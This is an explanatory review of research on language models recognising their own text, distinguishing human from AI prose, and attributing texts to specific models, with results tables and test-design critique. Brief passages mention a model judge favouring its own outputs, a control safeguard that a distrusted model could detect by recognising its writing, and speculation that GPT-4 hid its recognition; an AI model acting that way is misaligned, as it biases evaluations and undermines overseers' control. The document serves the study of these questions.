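# How language models tell their own text from human writing and from other models' text

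## What does it mean for a language model to recognise its own text?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces its own. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) run on these models. Self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish text it generated from text that people or other models wrote. Two related abilities are human-AI discrimination, which means deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and attribution, which means naming the model that wrote it. Models are far better at human-AI discrimination than at self-recognition. Their accuracy at attribution depends on when they were tested and how specific the name has to be.

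*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes how developers increasingly use one language model to check the output of another. A model acting as a judge may mark answers too generously if it can recognise them as its own. Recognising its own output is also a measurable part of a model's situational awareness, which is what safety researchers call its knowledge of itself and of the setting it runs in. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safeguard that inserts a weaker model's text into the context of a model that its operators distrust. If the distrusted model can recognise its own writing, it could notice the substitution.

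### How a model writes, and what it remembers

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The kettle began to", it might give "whistle" 55% and "boil" 20%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process, several hundred times for a 300-word answer. Because the draws are random, the same model will usually word its answer to the same question differently each time, so it can't tell whether it wrote an answer by answering the question again and comparing the two.

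Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) when a prediction is off. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a court judgment, but it has no settled habit of answering questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually do this by training the model further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

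In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) point out that a model gains nothing by recognising its own text during pretraining, because it is predicting a fixed body of text and never encounters the consequences of its own output. That body of text may include plenty of writing by older models, but none by the finished model, which doesn't exist yet. Post-training, by contrast, typically trains the model only on the assistant's side of the conversation. On G. and Lindsey's account, this sets the assistant apart from every other character whose words the model can predict, and a model that acts, rather than only predicting, could benefit from recognising its own words. Experiments are needed to show whether it does recognise them.

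None of this training gives the model a record of what it has written. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so they don't store which passages the model has produced. Within a chat, the model seems to remember its earlier replies because it rereads them. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its main interface to Claude as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation with each new message. According to the same documentation, the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, since a developer may supply invented ones. The appearance of a passage in an assistant turn is therefore only weak evidence that the model wrote it.

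In a new conversation even that evidence is gone. Some products save notes from earlier chats and show them to the model, but without such notes it has only the pasted text. A person can often remember writing a letter, but the model has to work from regularities in the prose. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this task "amnesic authorship attribution" in *AwarenessBench*, a set of tests of model cognition.

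### Three questions about one passage

Suppose that Google's model Gemini 4 Argon writes this (invented) passage for a newsletter:

> The ferry stopped running in October. Nobody announced it, exactly; the timetable simply grew quieter. By spring, people spoke of the far shore the way they spoke of childhood.

A reader pastes it into a new conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asks in three different ways who wrote it. The answers are also invented.

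| Question | Ability | Model's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person or an AI write this? | Human-AI discrimination | An AI | An AI |
| Did you write this? | Self-recognition | Yes | No |
| Which model wrote this? | Attribution | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |

The model gets the human-AI question right and the other two wrong, and these results are compatible. The half-retracted claim and the wistful last line might be habits that many models share. If so, they help distinguish AI prose from most human prose, but not Gemini's from Claude's. To answer "did you write this?", the model needs some feature that is common in its own text and rarer in everyone else's.

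When a model correctly says "yes, I wrote this", its answer also implies that the text is AI-written, since the model is an AI. A correct "no" gives much less information. If Claude had mistaken the ferry passage for a person's work, it would have denied writing it, and a scorer would have marked the denial as correct self-recognition. In attribution, a model could identify the source as Claude Opus 5.5 and still fail to claim the text because it did not know that it was Claude Opus 5.5. Some models do give the wrong name when asked who they are.

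Even "did an AI write this?" can be ambiguous, because a person can write up a model's plot and a model can polish a person's essay. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) therefore separate a document's ideas, what its author decided to say, from its prose, the words that say it. They count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and in one of their datasets the lightest such edit changes a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold. The two rules give different labels to the same lightly edited essay, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on that kind of document. The ferry passage avoids this problem because a single model produced all of it.

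### What "self" means

Most of this research builds on a definition from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which describes self-recognition as a model's capability to distinguish its own outputs from texts by other models or by people. The paper calls this reading "prosaic", in contrast to an "intentional" one. "Self" means only that the same underlying model produced the text and is now judging it, perhaps under quite different instructions. The paper does not claim that the model has a notion or representation of itself. Under this definition, a model can favour its own writing without recognising it, so researchers can measure whether the two are linked.

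The modest reading also allows cues that may look like cheating. For example, a model that tends to write at length might identify its own answer by picking the longer of two. Panickssery and colleagues accept verbosity as a means of self-recognition, which seems right under their definition. But the ability would be fragile, because the same model would pick the wrong answer whenever a rival's was longer.

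Li and colleagues give a stronger interpretation of the same sort of test. They treat self-recognition as a minimal form of self-awareness and compare it to a person who can tell years later that a painting is their own and not Van Gogh's. The comparison is generous to the model, since the painter may well remember making the painting. A score above chance fits their interpretation and a simpler one without self-awareness equally well, so it is safer to start with the simpler one.

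Researchers also have to choose how far the "self" extends. St. Amand and colleagues note that it could cover the same running copy of a model, its whole family, or AI-generated text in general. With the broadest definition, self-recognition would be the same as human-AI discrimination, leaving no gap to explain. The usual choice is the same version of the same model, which makes the ferry answer wrong.

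### Pairwise and individual tests

In a pairwise test, the experimenter shows the model two texts, one of them its own, and asks which one it wrote. Guessing scores 50%. The main problem is that the order of the texts affects the model's choice. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the other text in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Meta's Llama 2 in 89%, averaged over their tasks. To correct for this, they present every pair in both orders, take the probabilities the model gives to the answers "1" and "2", rescale them to add up to one, and average the model's confidence in its own text across the two orders. A model that always puts 0.9 on the first text will score 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, which averages to 0.5, the same as guessing.

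In an individual test, the model reads one text and says whether it wrote it, yes or no. This is closer to what happened with the ferry passage, and it is harder because the model has nothing to compare the text with. The results are also easier to score in a misleading way. Suppose a model reads 100 of its own texts and 100 by others, and says "yes" to 90 of its own and 85 of the rest. It would be true that the model recognised 90% of its own texts, but this would be little evidence that it can tell them apart, because it said "yes" to the others almost as often. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of computer code, instead looks for a gap between the two rates of "yes", which is five points in this example. St. Amand and colleagues average the model's accuracy on its own text and its accuracy on other text. Here that gives (90% + 15%) / 2, or 52.5%, while a model that says "yes" to everything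 scores 50%.

The opposite habit, answering "no" to most texts, distorts results just as much. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 rarely said it had written a text, even when it had. *Know Thyself?* (2025) used sets of 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten models, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. Accuracy on an individual test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the texts the model wrote.

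The choice of rival author matters as much as the format. Li and colleagues, following an earlier test by Laine and others, have a model continue a 128-character opening and pair its continuation with the original human one. The model must then identify which of the two authors it is. Guessing scores 50%, but a model that can identify itself as an AI and distinguish AI prose from human prose will get full marks, even if it can't distinguish its own writing from any other model's. In another part of the test, the model is given a labelled pair of texts by the two authors and must assign a new pair to them. It can do this by matching styles, without identifying which author it is. Results against human text should never be averaged with results against other models' text, because only the second kind requires something particular to the model.

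In attribution, the chance level depends on whether the model is given a list of candidates. *Know Thyself?* also gives models the list of ten candidates and asks which one produced the text, so guessing scores 10%. Desai and colleagues give no list, so there is no fixed chance level. A model that always answered "Claude" would score the percentage of texts that Claude had written.

### Developer, family, version

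The question "Which model?" can be answered at three levels of detail. The developer is the company, such as Anthropic. The family is a line of models from that company, such as Claude Opus, and the version is one exact release, such as Claude Opus 5.5. In the ferry example, the answer "Claude Opus 4.5" is wrong at all three levels. If Claude Opus 5.5 had written the passage, the same answer would have been right about the developer and the family but wrong about the version.

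A model's accuracy can differ several-fold depending on whether it is scored on naming a text's developer, model family or exact version. In November 2026 Desai and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to name the source of texts by 34 models from 11 developers. In the same set of answers, it named the right developer for 60% of the texts, the right family for 41% and the exact version for 11%.

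Papers use terms such as "family" differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) aims to identify the "family" behind a text, but its GPT family runs from GPT-3 through GPT-6, which is closer to grouping models by developer. Its formal set-up is still useful because it separates the model that produced a text from the conditions it was produced under, including the subject, the prompt and the rest of the model's context. The task is to identify the family while those conditions vary. Varying the conditions matters because a method that works on news summaries may rely on how a model summarises news, and may fail on the same model's short stories.

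Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger and more capable model (the teacher), makes the levels even harder to tell apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Teacher and student may belong to different companies. If the student picks up its teacher's phrasing along with its skills, a judge may attribute the student's text to the teacher.

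A judge would need to find a signature, meaning regularities in a model's text that set it apart from text by other sources. These can be favourite words, punctuation habits or ways of laying out a page, and they count even if the model cannot report them. Outside software can often detect them. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers trained a classifier to identify which of five chat systems had produced a text. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was still 88.9% when the words of each text were shuffled, and 73.1% when it used only formatting marks, such as headings and bullet points. The classifier was trained on labelled examples from all five systems, whereas a model judging the ferry passage in a new conversation has no samples to compare it with, not even of its own writing.

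## How much better do models separate their text from human text than from other models' text?

In most experiments that test both comparisons, language models distinguish their own text from human text more reliably than from other models' text. Models from 2023 and 2024 often did fairly well against human text but no better than chance against other models' text. Models have since become much better at telling human text from AI text, and in November 2026 three leading models correctly labelled the prose of 94–95% of documents. This doesn't establish whether they have also become better at recognizing their own text.

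### Early tests with fables and news summaries

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues (2023), in *Turing Mirror*, ran a pairwise test at a hackathon. They took 189 short fables by human writers, each with a moral, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 write new fables with the same morals. Each model then judged 1,890 pairs, counting both orders. In some pairs it had to identify its own fable, and in others it had to tell a human fable from one by another model. The team adjusted the scores for each model's tendency to favour the first or the second fable.

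| Judge | Own fable or a person's | Own fable or another model's | A person's fable or another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 34.5% |
| Claude 2 | 63.0% | 53.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4 | near 50% | 34.9% | 28.0% |

All three models identified their own fable more accurately when the other fable was written by a person than when it was written by another model. Against another model's fable, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by 17 points, Claude 2's fell nearly to chance, and GPT-4's fell well below chance.

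The last column is puzzling. If GPT-3.5 succeeded with the human fables by spotting AI prose, it should also have done well when the AI fable came from a different model, but it got only about a third of those right. A judge that saw no difference would get about half right, so a score this far below half suggests that the model did notice a difference but attributed the fables to the wrong authors. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues speculate, while warning that they lack evidence, that GPT-4 could recognise its own text but was unwilling to admit it. A badly worded question could produce the same result, and the team lists its use of one wording per task as a limitation.

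Panickssery and colleagues ran a larger experiment with news summaries in 2024. They took 1,000 articles from XSum, which pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by a person, and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail, which pairs each with a few short highlights. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote summaries in the same formats. The researchers then made punctuation and capitalization consistent and deleted openings such as "Here are some highlights from the article", which would have given the model away. In the pairwise test, the judge saw the article along with the two summaries, and the researchers scored its answers over both orders of the summaries.

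GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could all tell their own summaries from human ones more easily than from other models', and Llama 2 could tell its own only from human ones. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate across comparisons with human summaries and those of the other two models. GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its summaries from GPT-4's. The researchers expected GPT-4 to tell its summaries from Llama 2's more easily than from GPT-3.5's, since Llama 2 is less similar to it, but in the pairwise test it did not.

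The paper shows the pairwise results for each rival only as a chart, but it gives exact figures for the individual test. Each score is the judge's confidence in "yes" for its own summary, divided by the sum of that confidence and its confidence in "yes" for the rival's summary of the same article. A score of 0.5 means the judge was equally confident in "yes" for both summaries. The researchers added Claude 2 as a rival for this test.

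| Judge | Dataset | Human | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSum | 0.710 | 0.638 | 0.526 | – | 0.561 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.715 | 0.619 | 0.602 | – | 0.634 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSum | 0.581 | 0.514 | – | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.518 | 0.502 | – | 0.493 | 0.498 |
| Llama 2 | XSum | 0.502 | – | 0.498 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.495 | – | 0.495 | 0.501 | 0.503 |

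GPT-4 scored about 0.71 at telling its own summaries from human ones and between 0.53 and 0.64 at telling them from other models' summaries. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than chance against human summaries and practically no better than chance against other models'. Llama 2 was at chance against both, so whatever helped it against human summaries in the pairwise test did not help when it had no second text for comparison.

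### Why "this one is AI" is enough to win

A judge that always tells AI text from human text, but can't tell its own writing from other models', would score 100% against a person, because it only has to pick the AI text, and 50% against another model. With one human rival and two model rivals, as in the pairwise test, its average would be (100% + 50% + 50%) / 3, or 66.7%. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that the judge could recognise its own writing fairly well, when it can't do so at all. Adding more human rivals would raise the average further without any change in the judge.

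GPT-4's 73.5% looks less impressive next to that figure. If the three rivals counted equally, it is still slightly higher than GPT-4 could score just by telling human text from AI text, so GPT-4 must also have had some ability to tell its own text from other models' text. The paper also reports GPT-4's average confidence in its own summary, which was 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.672 on XSum, almost exactly what the imaginary judge would get.

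GPT-3.5 behaved much like the imaginary judge, but was less accurate. In the individual test it put an average of 88% on "yes" for its own summaries, 89% for GPT-4's and 86% for Llama 2's, but 77% for those by people. GPT-4 rarely favored "yes", averaging only 3.9% for its own summaries, 3.0% for GPT-3.5's and 1.3% for people's. Its average for Llama 2's summaries was 19.5%, far higher than for its own. That is hard to reconcile with its scores of 0.62 to 0.64 against Llama 2, unless it was very confident that it had written a minority of those summaries and rejected the rest.

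A judge can also score well by picking the text it rates higher. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson et al., 2024) found that models asked to identify their own answer tend to pick the one they rate best. A strong model that did this would often be right, because its own answer would often be the best, and a weak model would often be wrong.

This explanation could apply to the news summaries. Human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so choosing the better summary would have helped GPT-4 a little. The three models also tended to rate human summaries below those by models, so this method would have worked best against human summaries. Before any extra training, the more confidently GPT-3.5 recognised an XSum summary as its own, the more it tended to prefer that summary, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.41 (1 would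 be perfect agreement).

Panickssery and colleagues argue the reverse, that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. When they labelled each XSum summary with its author, GPT-4's preference score for its own summaries was 0.73, and it fell to 0.32 when they swapped the labels. So GPT-4 evidently favoured text labelled as its own, at least on that dataset. On CNN/DailyMail the swap made little difference (0.94 and 0.89). Because the summaries were labelled, this experiment can't show how GPT-4 judges authorship without labels.

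### What training on labelled examples adds

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 did badly because its summaries contained nothing to distinguish them from another model's. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on labelled pairs from 500 articles and evaluated them on 500 others. They report that both models exceeded 90% accuracy.

The detailed results support this claim for GPT-3.5, whose average score rose from 0.535 to 0.896 on XSum and from 0.481 to 0.959 on CNN/DailyMail. A model could reach only 0.667 by detecting human text perfectly, far below 0.959, so GPT-3.5 must have also learned to tell its summaries from those of other models. The results for Llama 2 do not support the claim, since its scores after the same training ranged from 0.454 to 0.793.

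The summaries therefore had distinguishing features that GPT-3.5 could learn from a few hundred labelled examples. Before training, it seems to have lacked information about which features were its own. Part of what it learned also carried over to the other dataset, where it scored 0.738 or 0.764, depending on which dataset it was trained on. In the individual test on CNN/DailyMail, the trained model scored 0.806 against Claude 2, although none of its training pairs came from Claude 2. Human summaries were still the easiest to distinguish from its own, at 0.888, while those by GPT-4 and Llama 2 were the hardest, at about 0.72.

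Like those of a trained outside classifier, these scores depend on labeled examples. Surface features such as length can also change them substantially. In a control experiment, researchers trained GPT-3.5 to choose the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries. It then scored 0.169 when asked which summary it had written, presumably because it kept choosing the longer one and its own summaries tended to be shorter.

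### Llama 3 and the length of a text

The continuation test that Laine and others published in 2024, as part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, always pairs the model's text with the human original. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) describes this test as harder than the summary task and reports that several larger models succeeded at it, though the small Llama 2 chat model did not. The same objection applies to these successes. A model might even reject the original because it had seen that passage in pretraining.

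Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (not Arjun Panickssery, who studied news summaries) investigated how a model recognizes its own text. They tested Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and its base model on summaries and continuations from four datasets with at least 1,000 texts each. At first the chat model did surprisingly well, telling its own text from human text in all four datasets and from other models' text in three.

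The researchers then noticed that the chat model was using length to choose. Its texts were longer than the human ones in three of the datasets, and often longer than those of other models. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to equal length, the model became much worse at telling its own writing from other models', or could no longer do it at all. The one exception was text by its own base model, which was sometimes so broken that it was easy to spot. The chat model could still tell its texts from human ones at a rate above chance, though mostly less well than before. In the fourth dataset, Dolly, the human texts were longer, so choosing by length had misled the model and trimming improved its score.

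The base model also responded to differences in length, but it wrongly treated the shorter texts as its own. The chat model correctly treated the longer ones as its own. As Ackerman and Panickssery point out, the chat model may have gained real knowledge of how it writes during post-training, though length is still a fragile cue.

The individual test measured how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a person's text on the same material. Random guessing would score 50%.

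| Dataset | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSum | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Dolly | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model was reliably above chance on every dataset except Dolly, while the base model wasn't reliably above chance on any. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model probably needs experience of its own outputs, which it gets in post-training, before it can recognise them. The base model may instead have failed because it can't make sense of a question about what "you" wrote, since it hasn't been trained to be an assistant. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The base model was also poor at telling the chat model's text from human text, so it didn't fail only because its own writing is less distinctive.

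The chat model also made little use of perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens in a text and is usually lower for the model's own text than for human text. In the Situational Awareness Dataset, the chat model's own continuation had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs with human text, so always choosing the lower-perplexity text would have given a nearly perfect score. The model's actual choices had practically no correlation with perplexity (−0.04). On the CNN/DailyMail articles, the same rule would have picked Llama 3's own summary in 88% of pairs against Claude and 65% against GPT-4.

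### A direction for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Panickssery also examined the chat model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads text. They selected 290 pairs in which the model had correctly identified its own text and correctly said that a person's text was not its own. They recorded the activations just before each answer and averaged the difference between the two cases. The result was a vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. They then removed the parts of the vector that related only to producing particular answers, such as "A", "Yes" or "I".

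Adding enough of this vector in the middle layers made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. In one open-ended example, the model first suggested that a journalist had written a news item about election lawsuits. With the vector added, it said that it had written the item itself. Subtracting the vector had a modest effect on an unrelated question about recognising a person's name, but adding it had none, so the vector does not just represent agreement.

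Two further experiments suggest that the model normally uses this direction. Removing it from the activations cut the share of texts that the model claimed as its own from about 50% to under 30%. Adding it only to the activations for the text under judgment, and not to those for the answer, also changed the model's verdict, even when the model was choosing between two texts and did not have to claim one outright.

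The direction's meaning is less clear. The texts that matched it best were cheerful and conversational, and the worst matches were unpleasant or highly technical. Ackerman and Panickssery observe that post-training encourages the first kind of text and discourages the second. Many chat assistants' output would fit the same pattern. The researchers built the direction entirely from contrasts between the model's own text and human text, so it may well combine the idea that a text sounds like an assistant with the idea that the model is that assistant. To show that it tracks Llama 3's writing in particular, they would need to compare Llama 3's text with text by other chat models.

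### Human-AI discrimination by late 2026

Until recently, researchers had little confidence in asking a model whether a text was AI-written. Desai and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured one answer and did worse than detectors trained for the purpose. In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* was widely mocked for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai and colleagues report that by November the strongest models matched the trained detectors.

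The researchers' main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Each model read one document at a time, without tools or writing samples, and estimated how much of the prose an AI had produced. They counted an estimate of at least half as a verdict of "AI". They divided the documents into four cases, by the source of the ideas and of the prose, and gave each case equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon were right about the prose 94–95% of the time.

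Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Gemini 4 Carbon labelled one as AI-written and Pangram labelled none. A difference of one document is too small to rank them.

A smaller sample of 860 documents makes it possible to compare models from different years. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55% accurate on prose, hardly better than a coin toss. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Across 61 models, accuracy on this sample rose closely with general capability (a correlation of 0.94). The results for each kind of document show where the strong and weak models differ:

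| Model | Human ideas, human prose | AI ideas, human prose | AI ideas, AI prose | Human ideas, AI prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.6% | 93.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7% | 76.0% | 95.1% | 61.9% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 56.0% | 89.5% | 53.4% | 71.1% |

The leading models make most of their mistakes on documents in which a model wrote up or polished a person's ideas. Some of these documents contain only light edits, so answering "human" is not always a serious error. Excluding these documents, the three leading models in the main test score 98–99%, against 98% for Pangram. The open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also make mistakes when a person retells a story that a model thought up. They seem to mistake AI ideas for AI prose, which Fable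 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon never did in this sample.

High scores on public datasets could reflect memorization, since the documents may have been in a model's training data. To check, the researchers used 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released, the models' labels matched Pangram's for 93–98% of the articles. The news test is weaker evidence because nobody can confirm who wrote those articles, and Pangram could be wrong.

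Dates are another possible shortcut. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued from a date that the text must be older than language models. When it argued this way about texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy fell from about 80% to 35%. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four verdicts on prose, no more than when they read the same document twice. These models, at least, seem to mention dates more than they depend on them.

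### Comparing these results with self-recognition

None of this required a model to recognise its own writing. In the test with new stories, Desai and colleagues found little sign that such recognition helped the detectors.

*AwarenessBench* tests self-recognition in 18 models from 2024 and 2025, but Li and colleagues compared each model's text only with human text, so a high score could reflect the same improvement in telling human from AI text that Desai and colleagues measured. The comparison with people is also of little use. All three volunteers in a pilot scored 100%, so Li and colleagues left the task out of the main human study and gave people a fixed score of 100%. In tests that compare a model's text only with other models' text, such as the ten-model set in *Know Thyself?*, a model can't score well just by telling human text from AI text.

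The nearest comparison for the models of late 2026 comes from attribution. Claude Fable 5.2 was very accurate at telling AI text from human text, but it rarely named the exact model version that wrote an AI text. This doesn't measure self-recognition, because a model could recognize its own writing well and still be unable to identify which other model wrote a text.

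## Why is human text easier to set apart than another model's text?

One explanation is that chat assistants may write more like each other than like people, because they learn from much the same text and go through similar post-training. Another is that identifying which model wrote a text means choosing among dozens of candidates, rather than just between human and AI. A model may also lack labelled examples of its own writing, since its training data include plenty of text that is recognisably human or AI but almost none marked as its own.

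These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the gap. Distance is the best documented, but it can't explain the whole gap, because classifiers trained on labelled examples can almost always identify which model wrote a text.

### How similar are different models' texts?

Post-training seems to move models away from human prose. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. It scores each continuation on its word-for-word matches with a large collection of human text, giving longer matches higher scores. The post-trained models scored lower than the base models.

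Models from different companies also differ from human writers in some of the same ways. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the grammar and word choice of models and people across genres including conversation, fiction and academic writing. All the models tended to use longer words than people did. They also used more present participle clauses ("she left the stage, smiling at the crowd") and more nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("the destruction of the bridge"), except that Alibaba's Qwen models did neither when they wrote stories. A judge that recognises these habits can use them to spot AI prose, but they help little in choosing between two assistants that both have them.

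In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied whether models also arrive at the same ideas. They had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, 50 times per request. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and measured the similarity between embeddings. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0. Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and their advertisements for the same iPhone case shared whole phrases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

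Those scores look high, but Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare them with. They compared them only with pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two people's answers to the same request would easily score higher than that, just because they share a subject.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried a stricter comparison using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was roughly 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. The least similar pairs of models in the original study were therefore about as similar as two answers that shared only a topic.

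Some convergence remains after this correction. In the original study, same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity and may choose that metaphor just as often. The researchers tried to collect human answers to three prompts but didn't use them because they suspected that most were AI-written.

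Another of their measurements is more relevant to recognising authorship. They measured the similarity between answers to different requests, and it averaged 0.111 when one model wrote both answers and 0.109 when two models did. This kind of embedding score hardly depends on who wrote a text, so two models' answers can score 0.8 and still be easy to tell apart by their wording. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) similarly notes that automated measures of diversity may miss distinctions a human reader would notice.

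### Stories with a human comparison

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, directly compared stories written by models and by people. They took 10,272 short stories from published anthologies, used a Gemini model to infer a writing prompt from each one, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the originals, this produced 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the narrator explains its theme.

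The researchers treated the answers as coordinates, found the average position of each source, and measured the distances between them. The average distance was 6.6 units between the human stories and a model's, and 4.3 units between two models' stories. The model closest to the human stories was still 6.2 units away, slightly more than the 6.0 units between the two least similar models. Narrators explained the theme 77% of the time in the AI stories and 52% of the time in the human ones, and 79% of the AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones.

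This is good evidence for the distance explanation, at least in fiction, though the set-up may exaggerate the gap. The human authors never saw the prompts, which the researchers derived from the finished stories. The models had to expand a short description into a story, and any writer doing that might produce a tidier plot. The researchers also chose the questions because they separated the six sources, so the distances don't measure similarity in general.

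Some evidence suggests that models' styles converge in nonfiction too. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected 1,428 replies from 120 conversations between models and a simulated user. Desai and colleagues cite the paper as showing that leading models from different developers share a dense style that people find harder to read.

The shared style also changes over time. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares texts about health misinformation by six models from 2024 and six from 2026. The main stylistic difference separated all six older models from five of the six newer ones. The older models used more nouns and cautious phrases, while the newer ones used more contractions and seemed to address the reader directly. Models of the same generation may therefore be especially hard to tell apart, even when they come from rival companies.

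Models can write like one another without each being repetitive. *SlopBench* (2026) reports that every model it covers used more diverse language than the human texts chosen for comparison. Russell and colleagues, however, found that human stories varied more in their narrative choices. The two findings don't conflict, because a model can have a large vocabulary and still tell the same few kinds of story. Neither finding measures how similar different models' texts are to each other.

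### How a small difference adds up over 300 tokens

An invented example shows how distance and the number of candidates combine. Suppose a judge knows exactly how likely each candidate author is to write each token. A token that is 5% more probable from an AI than from a person multiplies the odds that the AI wrote the text by 1.05, and each later token multiplies them by its own factor. Adding the logarithms of these factors is easier than multiplying the factors themselves. The natural logarithm of 1.05 is about 0.05, measured in units called nats.

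Now suppose that a model's text gives an average of 0.05 nats of evidence per token that an AI wrote it and not a person. Suppose it gives only 0.005 nats per token that this model wrote it and not some other model. The calculation is:

log-odds = number of tokens × average evidence per token

odds = e^(log-odds)

For a text of 300 tokens, or somewhat over 200 words, this gives:

| | AI or human | This model or one other |
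|---|---|---|
| Evidence per token | 0.05 nats | 0.005 nats |
| Log-odds after 300 tokens | 15 | 1.5 |
| Odds in favour of the true source | about 3.3 million to 1 | about 4.5 to 1 |
| Confidence in the true source | over 99.9999% | 82% |

The last row assumes equal priors, meaning that the judge considered both sources equally likely before reading the text. The evidence per token differs by a factor of ten, but the odds after 300 tokens differ by a factor of more than 700,000, because each token's evidence multiplies the odds. The judge would need only 30 tokens to reach 82% confidence that an AI wrote the text. It would need 3,000 tokens to identify which model wrote the text as confidently as it can identify the text as AI-written after 300.

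The second case gets harder with more candidates. Suppose there are nine rival models, all equally distant from the true author, and all ten candidates are equally likely at the start. The true author has a weight of 4.5 and the rivals have a combined weight of 9, so the judge's confidence in the true author is 4.5 / (4.5 + 9), or about 33%. Each rival gets about 7%. The judge would need around 440 tokens to reach 50% and around 880 to reach 90%.

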